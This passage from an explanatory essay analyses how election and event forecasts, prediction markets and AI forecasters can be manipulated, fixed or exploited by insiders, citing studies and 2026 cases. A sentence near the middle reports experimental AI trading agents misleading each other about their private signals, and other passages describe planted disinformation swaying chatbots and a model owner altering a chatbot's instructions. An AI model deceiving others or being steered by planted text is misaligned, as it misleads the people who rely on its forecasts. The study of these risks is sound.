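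Some evidence suggests that campaigns react. In Geneva's two main newspapers, political advertising rose for one day, three days after a poll showed a closer result. That was too late to explain the first rise in turnout. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, G. Elliott Morris (2026) says that campaigns and investors decide early in the autumn how to allocate resources, and that good forecasts matter most then. His company, FiftyPlusOne, sells forecasts to both.

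Some strategists are wary of market odds. The Democratic strategist Steve Schale objects that bettors don't represent voters (Kennard 2026, *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns*). That is a good reason not to treat a market as a poll, but traders don't have to resemble voters to predict how they will vote.

A confident forecast could attract or deter donors, depending on what they want. Donors who want to change the result should give to close races, as parties do. Those who want access to the winner should give to the favourite, and a forecast lets them identify the favourite sooner. If many donors want access, an early forecast would help the favourite win by bringing in more money.

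Candidates often have to decide whether to run more than a year before the vote, when any forecast has a large error. If a forecast persuades a strong challenger not to run, the incumbent wins easily and the forecast looks right, even if the challenger could have won. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) lists South Carolina as a notable miss for the markets in November, because the Democrat Annie Andrews won there. If the odds had persuaded Andrews not to run, the markets would have appeared to be right.

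### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. Morris (2026) collected the final forecasts in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*.

| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (statistical model) | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (statistical model) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (prediction market) | 94.5% | 76% |
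| Kalshi (prediction market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist (statistical model) | about 93% | about 50% |

All the forecasts in the table were right about the House, but the table can't show which forecaster was best. The Brier score for a single event is always best for whoever gave the actual outcome the highest probability, even if that was 100%. Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on each of the last 95 days of the campaign, but those results largely reflect one disagreement about how well Democrats would do.

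Presidential elections are even harder to learn from, because they happen only every four years. Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), argue that too few have taken place to show whether any forecaster has skill.

Scores for individual races are more informative. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the campaign the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators. They did better close to election day, when the polls were out of date. Similarly, Williams (2026) found in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets mostly beat late polls at naming the winners of several key races.

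Human forecasters also did well. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that its forecasters had a better average Brier score than Polymarket on 16 races (0.086 against 0.101). Good Judgment sells these forecasts, and the figures assume that Democrats won Alaska, where the count was unfinished (the gap is wider if they lost). About two-fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. The races are also far from 16 independent tests, because they were held on the same day and a national swing moves them all together.

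Prediction markets had done worse elsewhere that year. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), pointed to big surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

Models and markets share a weakness. Fisher (2026) explains in *US midterms 2026* that both depend, directly or indirectly, on opinion polls and their past errors. In Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), Morris says that a polling error like those of the 2018 and 2022 midterms would give Democrats 54 Senate seats, while one like those of recent presidential years would leave them with 50, short of a majority. Markets also copy the models. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast misread partial counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues note that Republican odds on the betting site PredictIt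 then rose above 50% and US government bond yields jumped.

AI forecasters have the same weakness if they read the same polls. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), ten chatbots consulted polls and betting odds two weeks before the vote, and all ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would win the Senate. This was an informal test of general chatbots, each of which answered once, and specialised AI forecasters might have done better. Still, it suggests that ten AI forecasts of an election can carry little more information than one reading of the polls. Wilson's near-tie between bots and professionals covered many kinds of questions, so it doesn't show which group is better at forecasting elections.

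### Accepting the result

A confident forecast that fails could make people doubt the vote count. People who read an 87% chance of winning as a landslide, as many did in Westwood and colleagues' experiment, may find a narrow defeat hard to believe. An accurate forecast could have the opposite effect by warning the losing side in advance. There is little direct evidence for either effect.

Officials worry more about the betting, which could damage trust even if the odds are accurate. Levine (2026), in *Prediction markets place odds on election results*, reports their concern that market odds could erode public trust. PBS News' *2026's elections could test how skyrocketing trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026) reports their fear that confidence in elections will suffer if Americans think that people with money at stake are influencing the result.

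### Banning polls before a vote

Many countries restrict the publication of polls just before an election. In a 2002 survey of 66 countries for the polling associations ESOMAR and WAPOR, 30 banned publication for between a day and a month. Italy's ban covers the last 15 days of a campaign. Other rules apply only to exit polls, such as the French law that Belgian and Swiss media get around.

Exit polls can also raise turnout. During one Danish referendum, turnout rose in the final hours after an exit poll suggested the proposal might fail. Some observers concluded that the poll had saved the proposal, and the opposition Social Democrats proposed a ban on publishing exit polls before voting ends.

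A ban also affects some voters more than others. Before Switzerland's first national polls in 1998, turnout was higher in close referendums in municipalities that usually voted like the rest of the country, but not in those that didn't. Bursztyn and colleagues think people judged how close a vote was by their neighbours' views, which misled them if their neighbours were unusual. Once polls arrived, the difference disappeared. In a simulation where every poll showed average closeness, as voters might assume without polls, several important Swiss referendums could have gone the other way.

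Parties and trading firms can still commission polls during a ban on publishing them, so they have forecasts that the public doesn't. Voters can also ask an AI forecaster, which can estimate the odds from older polls, past results and the news. Judging by Wheeler's chatbots, its forecast would be worse without the latest polls, but voters could still get one.

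## Who gains by distorting a forecast?

When voters, donors and officials act on a forecast, someone can gain by changing the forecast without changing anything it describes. This forecast manipulation can work through trades on a prediction market, through polls, or through the material a forecaster reads.

The cost of moving a market price depends on how much money other traders will bet against the move. The gain depends on how many people act on the price, most of whom may never trade. If it costs $20,000 to hold a candidate's odds five points too high for a week, and each person who sees the odds gives the candidate one cent more on average, the campaign raises an extra $1,000 from 100,000 readers or $100,000 from 10 million. The best target for a manipulator is a market with few traders and many readers. In December 2025 CNN and CNBC agreed to use Kalshi's odds in their coverage, which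 adds readers faster than it adds traders willing to correct a small contract.

### Morale, policy and side bets

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, collected the odds that New York newspapers printed on elections between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 people bet the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent, and party officials bet openly. That year Democrats complained that money was going to Wall Street to make Woodrow Wilson look less likely to win, because farmers in upstate New York paid attention to the odds. Another story that year accused a financier with no party ties of moving the presidential odds to move the prices of other assets.

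Other manipulators might want to steer a decision. In 2003 the American government cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East, partly because critics feared that terrorists would place misleading bets. The market would not have offered bets on where or when attacks would happen. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that it could create a false sense of security or alarm if few people took part. The writer Matt Yglesias worried that coal and oil companies could be willing to lose money on a climate market if the distorted price helped to defeat a clean energy law.

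### The case for letting manipulators in

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yglesias in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, that rich companies with an agenda would make a climate market more accurate. Hanson and Oprea's *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) formalizes this argument, which depends on four conditions.

First, the manipulator's trades must be unrelated to the true answer, so that to everyone else they are like the trades of people who bet for fun.

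Second, other traders must know that somebody may be manipulating the price. If they all expect an oil company to push it up by five points, they subtract five points, and the company has wasted its money. Only the part of the push they can't predict affects the price.

Third, they must be able to profit by betting against it, which requires money and a contract that eventually pays according to the facts.

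Fourth, the extra profit must lead more traders to do research.

We can calculate the last step using Albert Kyle's 1985 model, which this kind of argument builds on. If n traders have each paid to learn the answer, each earns K/(√n × (n + 1)), where K is proportional to the amount of random trading. The price then removes n/(n + 1) of the uncertainty. In the table, K is 60 without a manipulator and 120 with one, and research costs 10.

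| Traders who do the research | Uncertainty the price removes | Profit each, no manipulator | Profit each, with manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 67% | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| 3 | 75% | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 80% | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 83% | 4.5 | 8.9 |

Adding the manipulator raises the number of traders who find the research worthwhile from two to four, and the price becomes more accurate, although the manipulator wanted the opposite. The size of this benefit depends on the model. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the extra noise from manipulators attracts just enough research to leave prices as informative as before.

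Hanson distinguishes this average effect from the effect of any one trade. If a company buys today and nobody knows why, the price goes up today. Hanson claims that prices are closer to the truth on average in a market where such buying is possible, which is little help to someone who needs the price to be right on a particular day.

Other traders can't always tell who is manipulating a market. In October 2024 one trader bet about $30 million on Donald Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and many people suspected he was trying to make Trump look strong. The trader turned out to be a Frenchman who had commissioned private polls. He won tens of millions of dollars, so anyone who had bet against him as a manipulator would have lost.

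### Manipulators in the laboratory

In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an experiment in which some traders earned a bonus for a higher price. These traders bid higher, but the others changed the prices at which they would accept a trade, and the market was as accurate as it was without the bonus. In a later study, *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues paid some traders to sway outsiders whose only information was the prices. The traders tried, but the outsiders' forecasts were no less accurate.

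Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could destroy its accuracy and mislead the people who relied on it. The offers to buy and sell still contained information, so an observer who saw every offer was better off than one who saw only the last price.

These results fit the third condition. Honest traders correct a distorted price if they have enough money to outbid the person distorting it.

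### Eleven trades and 817 markets

On 15 October 2004 a single trader drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes on TradeSports, an online market based in Dublin. Rhode and Strumpf found that the fall was indistinguishable from ordinary price movements five minutes after it began. A 13-point drop in September took about 45 minutes to disappear.

This failed to change the price for long, but it may have been cheap publicity. The October trader put in about $20,000 and got coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement cost $200,000.

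Nobody knows what those traders wanted, but the motive was known in an earlier experiment, where one of the two researchers was the manipulator. In 2000 he made eleven trades on the presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. He chose which party to back partly by the last digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index, so the trades contained no information. He placed them late in the evening, when few traders were watching and a distortion was most likely to last. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading. On average, half of the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. The effect lasted about a day when he traded in two related markets at once, as someone with real inside news might.

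Eleven trades are too few to detect a small lasting effect, because ordinary news also moves prices. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users trade a play currency that they could at the time convert into charitable donations. In each market, they chose at random whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or do nothing. No trade cost more than $2 at the site's exchange rate.

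| Time since the trade | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The direction of each trade was random, so the trade itself is the only plausible reason for the gap after 60 days. The effect also appeared in a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency users could exchange for dollars. Pushes of four points there cost $15.72 on average. The gap shrank, apparently faster than in the first experiment, but the markets pushed up were still higher on all six days with complete data.

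The two studies disagree less than they seem to. About a thousand people traded in Iowa's presidential markets, and polls gave them a good idea of what the price should be. The average Manifold market had 27 traders at the time of the push, and many of its questions had no other public forecast. Manifold markets with more traders than the median undid 33% of the push within a week, and the rest undid 17%.

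### When traders learn from the price

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the lasting effect with a simulation in which traders who dislike risk take turns to adjust their bets. Suppose a trader's own estimate is π and the price is p. After seeing the price, the trader bets according to

λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ is the weight on the price. When λ is zero, traders ignore the price as evidence. Even then, eleven traders with widely differing views undid only about 40% of a five-point push, because each would risk only so much money on their own opinion. When λ is one, they undid none of it, since everyone took the new price as the right answer. More traders, or traders who agreed to begin with, undid more.

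The experiment offers the best available evidence that an independent forecast helps protect a market price from manipulation. About 9% of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, so traders could compare the price with an outside forecast. Those markets reversed 47% of the manipulated price change within a week, compared with 23% for the others. The difference is only weakly significant, and questions on Metaculus may differ in other ways.

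AI forecasters could push λ in either direction. A bot that does its own research before looking at the price gives traders a second opinion, as Metaculus did, but one that copies the market's odds into its answer makes a distorted price seem independently confirmed. Suppose a popular AI forecast gets half the weight in the price, and the price gets half the weight in the forecast. If a manipulator's trades keep adding five points to the price, the forecast rises too, which lifts the price again. The price ends up 6.7 points too high and the forecast 3.3 points too high.

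A bigger manipulator may not do better. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their pushes lasted partly because a five-point move looked plausible, and that a very large one, such as a fall from 54 to 10, would look suspicious. But somebody who trades repeatedly in varying amounts could probably do more than they did with single trades. Rasooly and Rozzi also expect a push of a given size to last longer in very expensive markets, where it costs more to undo, though nobody has tested this.

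### A false alarm that justifies itself

All of these corrections rely on a contract that pays according to something the manipulator hasn't changed. Shares don't meet this condition if the company reacts to its share price, because manipulating the price can then change what the shares are worth.

*Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) studies a company that must decide whether to go ahead with a project. The numbers here are invented but satisfy the paper's conditions. A new factory will be worth 100 to the company if demand is high and will lose it 40 if demand is low, and the two are equally likely. The expected value is 30, so the company will build unless it learns something bad. It watches its share price because there is a 70% chance that a certain trader knows what demand will be.

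Suppose the trader knows nothing. They sell short in two rounds, each time selling borrowed shares that they hope to buy back at a lower price. Other people are also buying and selling at random, so nobody can be sure who placed an order.

- Two times in three, the first sale shows that the trader is not optimistic. The price of the project falls to zero before the trader has sold anything at a good price, and the trader gains nothing.
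- Two times in nine, a random buyer hides the first sale, which goes through at 33.3. The second sale gives the trader away. The company takes it for bad news and cancels the factory, and the trader buys the shares back with the project worth nothing, gaining 33.3.
- One time in nine, random buyers hide both sales. The company builds the factory, and the trader gains 3.3 on average.

The trader gains about 7.8 on average without having any information. The company loses a factory worth 30 on average, and once it has cancelled the factory, the low price is correct. Another trader who knew that the alarm was false could not profit by buying after the cancellation, because the factory will not be built.

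The trick works only with sales. A trader who bought without information might persuade the company to build a factory it would be better off without, but that would lower the value of the shares the trader now owns. The trick also requires a project that is only modestly attractive, a lot of uncertainty, and a company that expects to learn from the market. If the factory had been worth 90 on average, no plausible amount of selling would have made the company cancel it.

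The company is still right to watch its share price, because the trader is often informed. In this example, the company is worth 34.4 on average if it watches the price and 30 if it ignores it. A company could do better by committing to build after moderate selling and to cancel only after heavy selling. A regulator could also set a fee on short sales that deters the bluffer but not the informed trader, who earns more from the same sales because the company sometimes builds the bad factory anyway.

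The same reaction weakens honest warnings. If a trader knows that demand will be low and sells short, the company cancels and avoids a loss of 40, so its shares fall less than they would have and the trader earns less. In *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage*, Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012) argue that bad news therefore reaches prices more slowly than good news.

This theoretical result would be hard to confirm from market data. It predicts heavy selling followed by a cancelled project, but genuine bad news produces the same pattern.

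### Writing for a machine reader

A manipulator who trades needs somebody to take the other side of the bet, and that person gains if the price is wrong. But if a manipulator publishes a misleading article for AI forecasters to read, and it moves a forecast from 50% to 60%, nobody earns anything by moving it back unless people can also bet against the forecast in a market. Hanson's argument therefore doesn't apply to an AI forecast that people can read but not bet on.

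Evidence that planted text affects chatbots is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Later that year researchers led by Maxim Alyukov tested four chatbots and found the disinformation in only 5% of the answers and links to the network in 8%. They thought the chatbots did this mainly on topics that reliable sites had hardly covered.

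If that is right, a question that few people write about is as vulnerable as a market in which few people trade. AI forecasters should also improve most on people when the question is obscure. A forecaster that uses official records, as Preseen's did for Ethiopia's election results, is harder to mislead than one that relies on whatever a search returns.

Both audits checked whether chatbots repeated false statements, but neither measured how far such statements would shift a probability. Wheeler's test of ten chatbots before the midterms comes a little closer, since most changed their Senate prediction when they had no polls or odds to read. Nobody was trying to mislead the chatbots, but their forecasts clearly depended on what they read.

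AI traders may resist a distorted price better when they have information of their own. Galanis started some of his experimental markets at 30 cents and others at 50 or 70, as if a manipulator had moved the price before trading began. On average, the starting price had no detectable effect on whether the agents found the right answer, but it did matter in the hardest design, where they struggled to work out what the others knew. The agents also misled each other about their private signals, and a new set of agents did so more when Galanis told them what had happened in earlier markets, including what had been profitable.

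### The owner of the model

The owner of a popular AI forecaster could change the forecasts that millions of people see by altering one set of instructions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it began publishing the instructions. Users noticed quickly because the answers were so odd, but they would have had no way of noticing if a forecaster had given a candidate 55% instead of 52%.

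A scoring record exposes an owner who routinely distorts forecasts. Suppose the owner adds ten points to one party's chances on 1,000 unrelated questions where the honest forecasts average 50%. The forecasts then imply that the party will win about 600 times, but it wins about 500. The standard error is 16, so the gap is about six standard errors, far too large to be luck. But an owner who distorts only the forecast for a single important election would almost certainly escape detection this way. The ten points add only 0.01 to the expected Brier score for that question, and 0.00001 to the average over 1,000.

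Comparing several forecasters helps with the single election. If three undistorted forecasts would be 48%, 50% and 52%, and the owner of the first changes it to 70%, the median rises only from 50% to 52%. That protection disappears if all three draw on the same planted story, so the forecasters need separate sources of information as well as separate owners. Readers can check whether the sources are separate only if forecasters show their reasoning, as the firms in Bright Line Watch's comparison do. Owners could also disclose any bets they hold on the questions they forecast, but disclosure alone may not do much. Bettors in old New York often traded under their own names, and Rhode and Strumpf saw no sign that this made their market harder or easier to manipulate than the anonymous ones.

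Warning people about manipulation can also make them distrust accurate forecasts. In an experiment, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present, and that suspicion alone discouraged them from using the prices even when there was no manipulation. A candidate who is behind in an accurate forecast could therefore gain by persuading supporters that it is rigged, which costs less than rigging it.

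## Who gains by fixing or leaking the result?

A trader who pushes a price away from the truth usually loses money when the contract settles. Outcome manipulation, which means changing the event itself to profit from a bet, avoids this loss because the contract pays according to the result the manipulator caused. Confident forecasts can make outcome manipulation more profitable by lowering the price of a bet on an upset.

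Suppose a fixer can raise the chance of a result by 30 percentage points and stakes $10,000 on contracts that pay $1 each if it happens. At 50 cents, the fixer can buy 20,000 contracts, for an expected gain of $6,000. At 5 cents, the fixer can buy 200,000, for an expected gain of $60,000. Someone who turns a 95% chance into a certainty makes only about $526 on the same stake. The temptation therefore falls mainly on the favourite's players, because they can lose on purpose, while the underdog's players can't simply decide to win.

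In practice the fixer would make much less than $60,000. To sell 200,000 contracts at 5 cents, other traders would have to risk $190,000 to earn $10,000, and few would. If the price rises by one cent for every 10,000 contracts the fixer buys, the $10,000 buys only 100,000 contracts, at an average of 10 cents.

The same effort may also move a long shot's chance by fewer percentage points. A bribe that raises an even chance to 80% multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. If it also multiplies the odds of a 5% chance by four, that chance rises only to about 17%.

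| What limits the fixer | Expected gain at 50 cents | Expected gain at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Buying raises the price | $5,700 | $25,000 |
| The bribe multiplies the odds by four | $6,000 | $24,800 |
| Both | $5,700 | $7,400 |

With both limits, the long shot is only slightly more profitable than the even bet. But the limits are invented, and the second doesn't apply to a player who can throw the match alone.

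An AI forecaster that learns from past results can also allow for fixing, even without data on which matches were fixed. If fixers raise the underdog's chance from 5% to 35% in one match out of ten, underdogs win 8% of such matches overall, and the forecaster will give them an 8% chance. At that price, the fixer's expected profit falls from $60,000 to $33,750, before any of the other limits apply.

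### Traders who can change what they bet on

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled a company that lets its employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. Optimists buy contracts and then have a reason to help the project. Pessimists bet against it and have a reason to get in the way. Each employee i can pay to shift the project's log-odds (the logarithm of its odds of success), and does so until

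c′(mᵢ) = (πᵢ − p)/Aᵢ,

where mᵢ is the size of the shift, c′ is the cost of shifting a little further, πᵢ is the chance of success the employee believes in, p is the market price and Aᵢ is the employee's dislike of risk. People who disagree more with the price bet more, so they also interfere more.

Suppose two equally cautious employees put the chance of success at 80% and 20%. The price is 50%, each is 30 points away from it, and their efforts cancel out, so both efforts are wasted. If the project runs into trouble and the optimist now puts its chances at 50% and the pessimist at 6%, the price is 20%. The optimist is 30 points above the price and the pessimist 14 points below, so the optimist tries about twice as hard if the burden of effort rises with its square.

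In this model, betting makes the unlikely result a little more likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, with two such traders, this never makes it the favourite. The price also stays accurate because everyone knows that the others can interfere and allows for it, an assumption that fails when a fixer works in secret.

### Evidence of fixing

Researchers have mostly looked for match fixing in patterns of results. In 2006 the economist Justin Wolfers studied more than 40,000 American college basketball games and found that strong favourites won by just less than the bookmakers' point spread more often than he expected. He estimated that about 6% of strong favourites were willing to shave points, or deliberately win by less than they could. A confident forecast makes this form of fixing easier, because a team expected to win by 15 can win by 10 and still please its fans.

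Dan Bernhardt and Steven Heston disputed this in 2010. They found similar patterns in games where point shaving was unlikely, and suggested the cause was ordinary tactics, such as a team with a big lead running down the clock.

The evidence from sumo is stronger. A wrestler rises in the rankings if he wins at least eight of a tournament's 15 bouts and falls if he wins fewer. Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt found in 2002 that wrestlers who needed one more win on the last day to reach eight beat opponents who already had eight about 80% of the time, when their records implied about 49%. They did worse than usual the next time they met the same opponents, as if repaying a favour. In 2011 Japanese police found text messages in which wrestlers arranged the results of bouts.

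The sumo fixes worked because a bout mattered a great deal to one wrestler and little to the other. An accurate forecast of a football season could produce more matches like that. If a club's players learn in February that they will almost certainly finish in mid-table, bribing them to lose in March should cost less, though nobody has tested this.

Most fixes that investigators have uncovered involved fairly small sums. In 2013 Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported more than 380 suspicious football matches in Europe. Criminals made about €8 million betting on them, or roughly €21,000 a match, and paid about €2 million in bribes.

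### One pitch at a time

Fixing a cup final usually takes several players, and the fixer can't be sure that the other team hasn't also agreed to lose. Fixing a bet on a single baseball pitch takes only the pitcher, who gives up very little because he can still win the game.

Fixing a few pitches is also nearly impossible to spot from the results. Suppose 40% of a pitcher's opening pitches miss the strike zone, and he throws 60 of them in a season. If he deliberately misses with six, the expected number of misses rises from 24 to 27.6, a smaller increase than luck alone often produces. An accomplice who stakes $10,000 at 40 cents on each of those six pitches makes $15,000 on each. The profit doesn't depend on a confident forecast, because the accomplice already knows the pitch will miss. Even an excellent AI forecaster would leave a lot of doubt about an honest pitch.

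In November 2025 American prosecutors charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with rigging pitches for gamblers who bet on a pitch's speed or on whether it would be a ball or a strike. Prosecutors said the gamblers won at least $460,000, according to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026). On 7 December 2026 the jury convicted Clase on all four counts. It convicted Ortiz of conspiring to launder money but acquitted him of the other three charges, as Associated Press' *Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026) reports.

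Soon after the charges, Major League Baseball announced that its betting partners would cap bets on individual pitches at $200. In the example, the cap cuts the accomplice's gain from $15,000 to $300 a pitch, unless the accomplice can recruit many people to bet.

Some prediction market contracts depend on one person in the same way. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, call them "corruption-prone" and list yellow cards, what celebrities wear and the words an executive will use on an earnings call. During one such call, the head of a large cryptocurrency exchange read out every word people had bet on. In July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, settled a case against the former congressman George Santos. It found that he had posted misleading messages about whether he would attend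 the State of the Union address while trading a Kalshi contract on his attendance. Santos had to hand over about $17,570, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years.

### People who already know

An insider who knows the result gains from a confident forecast the same way a fixer does. If a contract is certain to pay $1, a $10,000 purchase makes a profit of $10,000 at a price of 50 cents and $190,000 at 5 cents.

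In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say Gannon Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant, helped plan the raid and used classified information to bet on it. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that he staked $33,934. The indictment puts his profit at $409,881, about 12 times his stake, which implies that he paid less than 8 cents per contract on average. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December.

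*From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million between them by betting on the American and Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. They bought contracts for as little as 10 cents. One account placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Israeli authorities had already charged a reservist and a civilian with betting on classified military plans.

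Information also leaks from companies. In May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making about $1.2 million from contracts on the company's unpublished ranking of the year's searches. *Trading on Violence*, by the economist Rajiv Sethi, reported signs of insider trading before the earnings announcements of companies that share an auditor. In September, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reported such a case.

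### How much trading is inside trading?

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so researchers can search the whole history for suspicious accounts. They can't see who owns an account or how the owner got their information.

Mitts and Ofir scored each account in each market on five signals: the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets, its size compared with the account's other bets, its profit, its timing and how one-sided it was. Between February 2024 and February 2026 they flagged 210,718 account-market pairs. These pairs were profitable 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in total.

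A win rate of 70% means little without the prices the traders paid. Someone who buys only contracts at 74 cents should win 74% of the time. According to Macey and Enriques, an August revision of the study found that the flagged traders held the winning side in 75.03% of cases, while the prices they had paid implied 74.35%. Profit was also one of the five signals used to flag trades, so the flagged trades were bound to look profitable.

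The revision offers better evidence for the trades with the highest scores, which made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the rest made $52.8 million less. Some of the top traders probably had inside information, but the same circularity applies to them, and skill or luck would produce the same pattern. In March, Mitts and Ofir described the $143 million as almost certainly a lower bound on abnormal profits, but they no longer do.

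Gómez-Cram and colleagues, whose work Macey and Enriques also describe, used stricter tests. They looked for implausibly good records in markets where insiders were likely, combined with suspicious timing and little concern for price. They found 967 likely insiders among 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. These accounts made up about 0.2% of trading and 1.3% of profits, and appeared in 6% of markets. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) attributes a count of 1,950 to the same researchers, apparently from an earlier version, so the total depends a good deal on how strictly they define a likely insider. Their method could also miss someone who bets only once, on a single secret.

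The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, looked for those people. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, reports that it searched for bets of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less, typically from new accounts whose owners cashed out and disappeared. It found 152 such accounts in military markets, with an average win rate of 97.2% and total winnings of $8 million. Bets at those odds shouldn't win nearly that often. But accounts whose owners cashed out are mostly accounts that won, so the selection explains part of the win rate.

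Another approach is to measure how far the price moved before the news. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) divides the price change before the news by the total change up to settlement. If a contract opens at 10 cents, reaches 17 cents just before the news and pays $1, the score is 7/90, or about 8%. The score is unreliable if the contract opened close to its final value or if nobody can say exactly when the news came out. It also needed changes for contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date, because their prices drift down as the deadline approaches even if nobody has inside information. Most documented insider cases involve contracts of this kind.

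Better AI forecasters will make it harder to tell insiders from skilled traders. A bot that predicts a military strike from flight records and shipping notices, then bets on it from a new account, would look much like a soldier betting on secret information. Gómez-Cram and colleagues partly avoid this confusion because their skilled traders were active in 78 markets on average, but a bot's owner could easily open a new account for each bet.

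### Charges and new rules

American law doesn't forbid people from trading just because they know more than the other side. To violate the CFTC's Rule 180.1, a trader must have deceived somebody or broken a duty, such as a promise to an employer to keep information confidential. A meteorologist with a better storm model can therefore bet on the weather, but a soldier can't bet on a raid he has a duty to keep secret.

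Even so, prosecutors may struggle with some cases. Appeal courts have narrowed the fraud laws by holding that confidential business information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company, and that some government information isn't property at all. The date of a raid, for example, is valuable to a bettor but might not count as property, because the army doesn't sell it.

Early in 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket tightened their rules to bar candidates from trading on their own races, athletes on their own leagues and employees on contracts about their employers. In August, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) described the platform's reports to prosecutors. In October, Kalshi examined a few small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot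 bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

Two new CFTC rules followed. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, explains that one requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, and that the new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027. This addresses the main weakness of the blockchain evidence, at least on the exchanges the CFTC regulates. The other rule, approved on 4 December 2026, covers which contracts exchanges may list. It replaces blanket bans with a two-step public interest test, according to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*.

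### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Rose (2026), in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, calls insiders' bets "ethically repulsive" but also one of the advantages prediction markets have over other forecasting methods. Anyone who wants to know what will happen should want the people who will make it happen to bet on it. Macey and Enriques add that a prediction market produces almost nothing except its price, so trades that make the price more accurate serve its purpose. Share markets also raise money for companies and hold people's savings, so insider trading can do more damage there.

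On the other side, insiders take money from everyone they trade with, and market makers widen their spreads to cover their losses, which drives other traders away. Mitts and Ofir object that much of the money comes from ordinary users. The platforms also seem worried, judging by ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), a report on their efforts to stop insider trading.

The available figures suggest that insiders have little overall effect on ordinary users' losses or on the markets' accuracy. Insiders take 1.3% of profits, so they can't be the main reason that ordinary users lose. Gómez-Cram and colleagues credit the accuracy mostly to about 3% of accounts, whose skilled owners work from public information. Macey and Enriques cite this to show that the accuracy comes from neither the crowd nor insiders. If so, banning insiders would reduce accuracy only slightly, provided that the ban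 didn't frighten off the skilled outsiders. A law against trading on any non-public information might frighten them off, since it would also cover a private poll or a better weather model.

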